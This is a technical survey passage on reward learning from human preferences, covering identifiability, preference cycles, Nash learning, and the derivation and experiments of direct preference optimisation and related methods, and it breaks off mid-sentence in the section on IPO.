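*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for checking whether a kind of data determines a reward well enough for a given use. It works out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data unchanged, and which would leave the result of each use unchanged. The data are good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged. The method also puts kinds of data in a partial order, from less ambiguous to more.

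Their results cover agents that move through many states. Leaving aside moves that never happen and the way a reward is split among random outcomes, some of them are:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state |
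| The optimal policy when randomness earns a bonus | Any potential shaping |
| The optimal policy when only reward counts | Any change that keeps the same best actions |

In the rows on comparisons, labellers can also compare sequences that start in different states, unlike people who compare answers to a single prompt. The bonus for randomness is equivalent to using a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

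Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones. A labeller who never makes mistakes picks C over B and B over A whether the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100, so the choices show only the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if labellers pick C over B 73% of the time, C's reward is 1 higher than B's. The optimal policy under a KL penalty depends on the gaps between rewards, so choices without mistakes would not be enough to determine it.

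Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also depends on seeing each pair many times. When a dataset includes a pair of answers only once, a reward model can estimate the gap between their rewards only by pooling similar pairs and relying on the Bradley–Terry formula. It is much safer to use comparisons to infer the order of two rewards than the size of the gap.

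Using a reward in a new environment requires still more information. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on where a move leads, many kinds of data do not constrain the learned reward for moves whose outcomes have changed.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how a second environment can help. They studied agents that earn a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$, and listed every reward consistent with such an agent's policy:

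$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because its probabilities in each state add to one. The remaining $n$ unknowns are free, which is why the policy does not determine $v$.

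The ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. If two agents share a reward but care about the future to different degrees, or face sufficiently different consequences for their actions, comparing their policies separates the two motives and determines the reward up to a single constant.

This remedy does not work when a whole answer counts as one move. Nothing follows the answer, so changing what comes next or how much it counts has no effect, and each prompt keeps its free constant in every environment.

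People sometimes compare unfinished behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did with clips of a second or two. Researchers usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is wrong. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. They propose that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in each clip depart from the best possible ones.

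Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret determine a reward with the right optimal policies, while preferences based on summed reward can fail to. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Changing this to a gain of 1 point per step leaves every summed-reward comparison between clips of equal length unchanged, but makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy. In a delivery game on a grid, the regret model also predicted people's choices better and led to better policies.

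The two models agree when both clips begin in the same state, have no random outcomes and run to the end. Complete answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions, so the dispute does not affect ordinary RLHF for language models, but it would matter for comparisons of unfinished answers.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the approach of Skalse and colleagues is only qualitative. Under it, any difference between the results of two candidate rewards counts as a problem, however small. They also criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treating it as the truth. They would instead choose the policy whose worst-case loss across the candidates is smallest, and use that loss to measure how uninformative the data are.

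In the A, B, C example, suppose nobody compares C but a developer knows its reward lies between 2 and 3. Assuming 2 when the truth is 3 leads to a loss of 0.118 on the penalised objective, and the opposite mistake to a loss of 0.107. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss gives C a probability of 0.65 and never loses more than 0.028. If C's reward has no limits, every policy's worst-case loss is unlimited, so the calculation is only as reliable as the developer's assumptions about answers outside the data. Lazzati and Metelli's own algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

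### Preferences that no reward explains

So far, at least one reward has always fitted. No reward fits if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. A 60% preference implies a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.405$. The three gaps around the cycle should add up to zero, because each option's reward is added once and subtracted once, but they add up to 1.216. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the same proof for a cycle with preferences of two-thirds.

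If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same reward. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Each answer beats one rival 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons overall, as equal rewards predict. The loss is strictly convex in the reward gaps, so no other gaps fit as well. With equal rewards, the reference policy is already optimal, so training doesn't change it.

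The loss hardly shows that anything is wrong. It is 0.693 per comparison, and it would still be 0.673 if the model predicted the true percentages.

The result changes if labellers don't compare every pair. If they never compare C with A, the best fit puts A's reward 0.81 above C's, although people prefer C to A. If they never compare A with B, B gets the highest reward. Missing comparisons leave parts of the reward undetermined when some reward explains the preferences, but when none does, the choice of pairs can determine which option ranks first.

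DPO has the same problem because it uses the same formula for choices, and Dong and colleagues extend their analysis to it. They also show that the problem can get worse when a reward model, which turns an answer into a list of features and then scores them, uses more detailed features. Finer features expose preference cycles that no score can fit, though coarse ones hide real differences between answers. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

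### Pooling people who disagree

Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three people rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a reward model is trained on all their choices together, its training data contains the cycle but doesn't identify who made each choice.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*. It can be the labeller's identity, the criterion the labeller had in mind, or anything else that affects the choice but is not in the reward model's input. The paper proves that if every pair of answers is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average chance that an answer beats the others.

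Borda count can rank another option above the majority's favorite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward even though most people like blue best. Without green as an option, blue would win.

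Pooling comparisons from different people can also hide how much a choice matters to each of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, who say whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then helps by 3.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If the low-income users gained only 2 units, mentioning it would do harm on average, yet the comparisons would be the same. They prove that, in general, no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, so the problem lies in the data as well as in the Bradley–Terry model.

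They tested a partial remedy on a public dataset in which some labellers picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. A standard reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs built from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Training on the helpfulness labels alone raised this to 52%. Training on the harmlessness labels alone cut it to 4%, but that model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

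Their own reward model outputs a range of scores for each answer. The range widens where the hidden criteria conflict, so a developer can judge answers by the bottom of the range. With one version, the harmful answer scored higher in 13% of pairs, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers did not train a policy on the scores, so these figures describe only how reward models rank given answers.

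### Nash learning

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replaced the single score with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and estimates the chance $P$ that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to derive the three percentages from three scores. How often each pair appears in the data also matters much less, although the model still has to extrapolate to answers that nobody compared.

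Without a score there is nothing to maximise directly, so the aim becomes a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the same solution to voting theory of the 1960s. In the 60% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 60% of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time wins exactly half the time against any other policy, so it is the equilibrium.

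Nash learning still trains the policy with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the current policy generates one answer and an opponent generates another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the policy's answer is preferred. In the main version, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies, and the game includes a KL penalty. Nash learning and DPO change two-stage RLHF in nearly opposite ways. Nash learning drops the scalar reward but keeps a separate fitted model, fresh samples and a reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO does without those three parts but still has an implicit scalar reward.

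Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects the diversity of people's preferences. Their example has three types of people, each indifferent between all answers except one pair. The first type prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C and the third prefers C to B. If the types make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, a policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always answers A. If the first type is instead slightly more common than the others, the policy always answers B. The equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%, and a small change in the population changes these only slightly.

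The sudden switch comes from maximising reward without the KL penalty that ordinary RLHF includes. In this example, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are about 0.01, −0.01 and 0. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, all three probabilities stay within 0.004 of a third. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, they become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The smaller $\beta$ exaggerates a trivial difference in reward, but the policy is still far from always giving the same answer.

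### When one number is enough

A single score can adequately summarize preferences even when it doesn't fit them exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the fitted reward ranks answers by their true average value. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't distort the ranking, but the ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others do.

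Cycles may also occur where they hardly matter. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that one answer can beat every other by a majority even if there are cycles among the rest. A policy that finds this winner doesn't need to rank the other answers accurately. Borda count can miss such a winner, as the colour example shows, but Dong and colleagues cite a recent proof that RLHF does respect majorities when only one person labels each pair.

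Munos and colleagues reply that reward can be the wrong target even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a risky policy produces an answer with reward 10 in 40% of cases and one with reward −3 in the rest, while a safe policy always produces an answer with reward 0. The risky policy has the higher average reward, 2.2, but people would prefer its answer to the safe policy's only 43% of the time. A policy that could produce any answer would always give the one with reward 10, so average reward and preference conflict only when a constraint, such as a KL penalty or the model's limited ability, prevents that.

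It is less clear how often people's preferences between chatbot answers form cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a more general preference model on cyclic data, but the researchers created the cycles themselves by taking existing ratings of answers and changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether language models' choices fit a single noisy ranking. Under such a ranking, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as reliably as A beats B or B beats C. The test rejected this pattern for nearly every combination of model and dataset. This is a concern for developers who use AI labels in place of human ones. However, the pattern can fail without a full cycle, in which C usually beats A, and the result provides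 little evidence about people.

A single score is hardest to justify when a dataset mixes judgements made for different purposes, as the helpfulness and harmlessness data did. With such data, a developer who recorded which instruction each labeller followed could fit a separate reward for each purpose and choose openly how to weigh them.

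## Direct preference optimisation (2023)

In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University trained a policy from comparisons in one step. They rewrote the reward in terms of the policy, so that fitting the reward to people's choices also trains the policy. This works because comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty doesn't depend on that constant.

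### The derivation

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

In the example with answers A, B and C and $\beta=1$, the optimal probabilities were 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each optimal probability by its reference probability and taking the logarithm gives −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Adding $\log Z\approx1.027$ to each gives back the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

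This looks like little progress, because $Z(x)$ is still a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting the expression for each reward, the two terms cancel:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigg(\beta\bigg[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\bigg]\bigg)$$

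Everything on the right is the probability of a finished text under a language model, which is cheap to compute.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is still unknown at this point. The last step is to put the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjust its weights $\theta$ until people's recorded choices are as probable as possible. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward*. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

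$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the ordinary reward-modelling loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output.

The same cancellation works for rankings of several answers. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on, and $Z(x)$ drops out of each choice. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that people use this version far less than the one for pairs. The derivation can also start from a divergence other than KL. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one such variant, f-DPO, which replaces DPO's logarithm with another function of the probability ratio.

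### What training does with one pair

Suppose a labeller prefers C to A. The table gives the loss on this comparison for three policies, with $\beta=1$:

| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of C | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 (the optimum) | −1.027 | 0.973 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
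| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (moved the wrong way) | 0.336 | −0.693 | 1.335 | 0.737 |

Training starts at the reference policy. Every implicit reward is zero there, even though A is two and a half times as likely as C, because the implicit reward measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference.

The last column comes from the gradient of the loss, which is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\Big]$$

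Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the bracket makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket scales the update. It is close to $\beta$ when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. One gradient step of size 1 from the reference policy raises C's score by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. B's probability rises slightly, although the labeller never looked at B, because A loses more probability than C gains.

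With many labels, the weights also determine where training stops. If C's true reward is 2 higher than A's, people choose C 88.1% of the time and A 11.9% of the time. Once the implicit rewards differ by the same amount, each comparison that C won pushes the gap wider with weight 0.119, and each one that A won pushes it narrower with weight 0.881, so the pushes cancel. DPO can therefore recover the size of a reward gap as well as its direction, provided that the dataset contains enough disagreement about similar pairs.

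The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy must move to match a given preference. To match the 88%, the policy must multiply the odds of C over A by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 when $\beta=1$ and about 485 million when $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO experiments. The larger factor corresponds to a change of 20 in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which is an average change of only 0.2 per token when spread over two 50-token answers.

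Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, using an older method called unlikelihood that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Since a log-probability has no lower limit, this method can keep lowering that of rejected answers indefinitely. Given forum posts to summarise, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over.

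The DPO loss contains no KL penalty as a separate term, so it isn't obvious what keeps the policy near the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes an analysis that expands the loss around the starting point. Write $u$ for the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. For small $u$,

$$-\log\sigma(u)\approx\log2-\frac{u}{2}+\frac{u^2}{8}$$

The term $-u/2$ favours a larger gap, much as a reward would. The term $u^2/8$ penalises moving $u$ away from zero, its value at the reference policy, so it acts like the KL penalty. But the KL penalty in reinforcement learning is averaged over the current policy's answers, whereas this penalty is computed only on the pairs in the dataset. The full loss also keeps falling as $u$ grows, so for a pair with a single label, the penalty weakens the incentive to widen the gap but never reverses it.

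### Why nothing is lost in theory

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ doesn't restrict which rewards DPO can learn, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Rewards that differ only by such a term form an equivalence class. Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, with the proposition that completes it, states that if $\beta>0$ and the reference policy gives every answer some probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

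To show that each class contains at least one, take any reward $r$ and let $\pi_r$ be its optimal policy. Solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The left side differs from $r$ by a term that depends only on the prompt, so it is in the same class as $r$, and the right side has the required form.

To show that there is only one, suppose two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ give rewards in the same class. The reference policy contributes the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels, and for some function $f$,

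$$\beta\log\pi'(y|x)=\beta\log\pi(y|x)+f(x)$$

This means that $\pi'(y|x)=\pi(y|x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so summing both sides over all answers gives $1=\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Therefore $f(x)=0$, and the two policies are the same.

In the running example, rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) are in the same class. The only member of that class with the required form is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973), for which $Z(x)=1$. Since $\beta\log Z(x)$ is also the highest value the KL-penalised objective can reach for the prompt, an answer's implicit reward at the optimum is its true reward minus that value.

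The theorem shows that DPO is equivalent to two-stage RLHF under ideal conditions. For any reward $r$ and any set of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss of $r$ equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy $\pi_r$, because both depend on the same reward differences. Every policy that gives each answer nonzero probability is optimal for some reward. So the two losses have the same minimum, and the policies that minimise the DPO loss are exactly the optimal policies for the rewards that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss.

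This argument holds only if both methods search over every possible function and the reinforcement learning stage finds the exact optimum. Real networks can represent only some rewards and some policies, and the rewards one network can represent may not correspond to the policies another can represent. When the comparisons don't determine a single answer, many rewards and many policies share the lowest loss, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them each method will find.

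### In what sense a policy is a reward model

The subtitle of the DPO paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Read literally, this is true of any language model, whether or not anyone trained it with DPO. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, spell this out. Take any fine-tuned model $\pi$ and any reference model, and define a reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its partition function is

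$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_y\pi(y|x)=1$$

and so its optimal policy is $\pi$ itself. Even the policy in the table that moved the wrong way is perfectly optimal for its own implicit reward.

The identity alone is therefore no evidence that a model's implicit reward reflects what people want. DPO training fits the implicit reward to people's choices, but how well it then ranks new answers has to be tested by experiment. The implicit reward depends on the reference model and $\beta$ as well as the policy, so the same policy has different implicit rewards relative to different reference models, and scoring an answer requires both models.

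Mitchell and colleagues used this reward without DPO. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a small base model from those of its fine-tuned version, which gives the implicit reward with $\beta=1$, and added the difference to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. For instance, they combined the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the difference between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions. This imitates the effect of fine-tuning the large model without training it. Some of the fine-tuned models had only learned to imitate conversations, which the identity allows. Averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models.

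The partition function is needed again in this application because it equals one only when the policy and the reward share a reference model, and here the large base model replaces the small one. Mitchell and colleagues couldn't compute this function, which sums over all texts, so they rescaled the probabilities at each token separately. This only approximates the true optimum.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

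DPO trains without a separate reward network, samples from the policy, or policy gradients, the reinforcement learning updates that PPO uses. It therefore needs no value function. DPO keeps two networks in memory instead of PPO's four, and a developer can unload the reference policy after running it over the dataset once and storing its log-probabilities. Lambert puts the saving at half the peak memory.

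DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry model, so it still has trouble with preference cycles and with labellers who disagree. It also still uses a reward, in another form. Lambert writes that people often misunderstand this point, and that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core".

Developers must still choose $\beta$ and the reference policy. Ideally, they would sample both answers in each pair from the reference policy and have people compare them, but they usually reuse public datasets whose answers came from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the answers people preferred and using the result as the reference policy, which brings it closer to the data.

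Dropping the reward model also limits which prompts can be used for training. DPO in its original form learns only from prompts with comparisons, whereas PPO can train on prompts that nobody has labelled, as it did for InstructGPT.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and simpler methods on three tasks. The first was artificial, so that they could measure the true reward. A version of GPT-2 had to continue the opening words of film reviews with positive sentiment, as scored by an existing classifier. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set. They then ran each method with several settings that controlled how far the policy moved from the reference, for 22 training runs in total, and measured the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

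DPO reached a higher reward than the other methods at every divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model.

That last result means that these PPO runs must have stopped well short of the optimum, and a flawed reward model can't be the reason, because they used the true reward. The optimal policy for a given $\beta$ has the highest reward possible at its divergence, since a policy with more reward and the same divergence would score higher on the objective. If PPO had optimised the true reward perfectly, no method could have beaten it. The test supports the claim that DPO is easier to optimise. It also shows that DPO can tolerate some error in its assumptions, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes noisy choices and the classifier always picked the more positive text.

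The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected in 2020. All methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make token choice more random, PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO declined much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, even though the team had barely tuned $\beta$ for DPO.

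In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, who gave 272 judgements. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if the judgements were all independent, but it is wider because most comparisons had two raters. The team also had GPT-4 judge the same comparison under two instructions. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when the instruction called for a concise summary, but 47% when asked only which summary covered the important points better, a narrow win for PPO. This 7-point difference is larger than the 4-point gap between the methods' win rates against human summaries. Rafailov and colleagues used the first instruction for their main results because it produced verdicts closer to people's.

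They then tested the same two policies on news articles, which neither had seen in training. At temperature zero, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO still outperformed PPO, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled posts, but GPT-4 usually preferred the reference summaries to either policy's.

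The third task was dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic. The comparison with PPO is weakest here because the team did not train their own PPO model, and the public one they tried did no better than an untuned base model with any prompt or temperature they tested. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute. DPO, applied to a model with 2.8 billion parameters, did as well as best-of-128 or better, with far less computation per answer. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the dataset.

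Some of those chosen answers were poor. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", the dataset's answer was 11. The DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the answer 11 and called it accurate.

These results showed that a simple loss could compete with the reinforcement learning of the time on models of up to 6 billion parameters. PPO is hard to tune, and the summarisation result used only one implementation of it, so the results don't establish that DPO is better in general. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether DPO would work at larger scales. They also asked whether it suffers from overoptimisation, because the dialogue model's quality fell slightly late in training. Lambert recalls that adoption was slow at first, partly because DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. The first popular model to use it, Zephyr-β, came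 out in October 2023.

### Other ways to avoid reinforcement learning

Several groups were looking for alternatives to PPO in 2023. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published a direct method from Google shortly before DPO appeared. Their loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}}|x)$$

The first part widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities with constant strength until the chosen answer's is $\delta$ higher, and then stops. The second part keeps the policy close to its starting point by continuing to train it, with weight $\lambda$, on a good answer $y_{\text{good}}$. This replaces the reference policy, so the method needs only one network in memory.

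With $\delta=1$, the setting in their experiments, the first part of the loss on the pair C and A starts at 1.916 and reaches zero when C is 2.7 times as likely as A. This target is the same for every pair, whereas DPO's depends on how strongly people prefer the winner and how likely the winner was at the start. Later papers rewrote the method to measure changes from a reference policy. *Cal-DPO* (2024) sets out that this version uses the same difference of log-ratios as DPO, but with a loss that becomes flat at a fixed margin. The method also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

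Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on the Reddit summaries, with a policy of 770 million parameters. One trained directly on the human comparisons. The other sampled eight summaries per post from the starting model, ranked them with a separately trained model and learned from the ranked pairs. Against human-written summaries, the starting model won 45% of the time, the direct version 83% and the version with a ranking model 86%. But these win rates came from the same ranking model used to create the second version's training pairs, which probably favours that version. The direct version's summaries also kept getting longer as training went on, so the team had to choose a good stopping point.

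Human raters preferred summaries from the version with the ranking model to those from Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time, but this advantage mostly disappeared among summaries of similar length. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on the direct version. Their best evidence therefore shows that developers can drop reinforcement learning, but not that they can also drop the separate model. The same is true of RRHF, another 2023 method, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. RRHF trains the policy with a ranking loss but relies on a reward model to rank the answers.

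Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, did the reverse for robots, and dropped the reward network but kept reinforcement learning. Their starting point was that a robot's value estimates already determine its rewards. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ the total to expect from the next state. For a fixed policy,

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

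They fitted $Q$ to people's comparisons using this formula, without training a reward network. They still had to improve the policy and its value estimates in repeated rounds, as reinforcement learning does. They note that the method reduces to DPO when an episode consists of a single move.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed both parts for tasks with many steps. They adopted the view of Knox and colleagues that people judge behaviour by regret, or how far each decision falls short of the best one. In these terms, each action has an optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$, which measures how good the action is relative to what the best policy would achieve from that state. If the agent earns a bonus for randomness with weight $\alpha$, a known result gives

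$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

People's choices then depend directly on the log-probabilities of the actions in each clip. The loss sums $\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ over the chosen clip, with later steps discounted, subtracts the same sum for the rejected clip, and applies $-\log\sigma$. It needs no partition function because $\exp(A^*/\alpha)$ already sums to one over the actions in each state. DPO is the special case with a KL penalty in which both clips have one step and start from the same prompt. In that case, the advantage is the reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and this difference is DPO's implicit reward.

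Hejna and colleagues tested this method on six simulated robot-arm tasks against one that fits a reward and then runs reinforcement learning on the same fixed data. When the robot received exact measurements of its surroundings and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the new method did better on five of the six tasks. When the robot received camera images, the two methods did about equally well, but the new one trained 1.6 times faster and had less than a quarter of the parameters. PPO did not consistently do better than the new method, even with 3.84 million extra steps of fresh experience.

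Hejna and colleagues generated the synthetic comparisons in those tests from the regret model that their method assumes. With a few hundred real human comparisons on simulated walking and hopping robots, the results were mixed. The method scored 109 to the two-stage baseline's 89 on one dataset, and 48 to the baseline's 72 on another.

The method of Hejna and colleagues also needed a correction for actions that nobody had compared, because a fixed set of comparisons does not determine the probabilities of those actions. They gave rejected clips less weight in the loss, so that among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, training favours those that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

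## Failures of direct training on a fixed dataset

The proof that DPO matches two-stage RLHF assumes that labellers have compared every kind of answer many times. In real datasets, most pairs have a single label, and almost none of the answers a model could give appear in any pair. From late 2023 on, researchers described four ways direct training on such data goes wrong. Several of their proposed fixes bring back parts of the reward modelling or reinforcement learning that DPO had removed.

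### Unanimous labels

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability $p$. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the reward gap at $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the formula for the optimal policy turns that gap into

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $p=0.8$, the odds of A over B quadruple when $\beta=1$ and rise by only 15% when $\beta=10$. If $p=1$, the odds become infinite for every $\beta$, so B's probability goes to zero even if the developer chose a large $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the reference.

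Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They add that the labels can be unanimous even when people are not. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. In one of their tests, the data had one label for each pair of three answers, with A above B and B above C. DPO learned to always answer A at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

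They trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability itself. An answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the distribution that produced the data, so no reward can exceed 1. The KL penalty stays the same. As with DPO, a rearrangement of the optimal policy gives a loss that needs no reinforcement learning:

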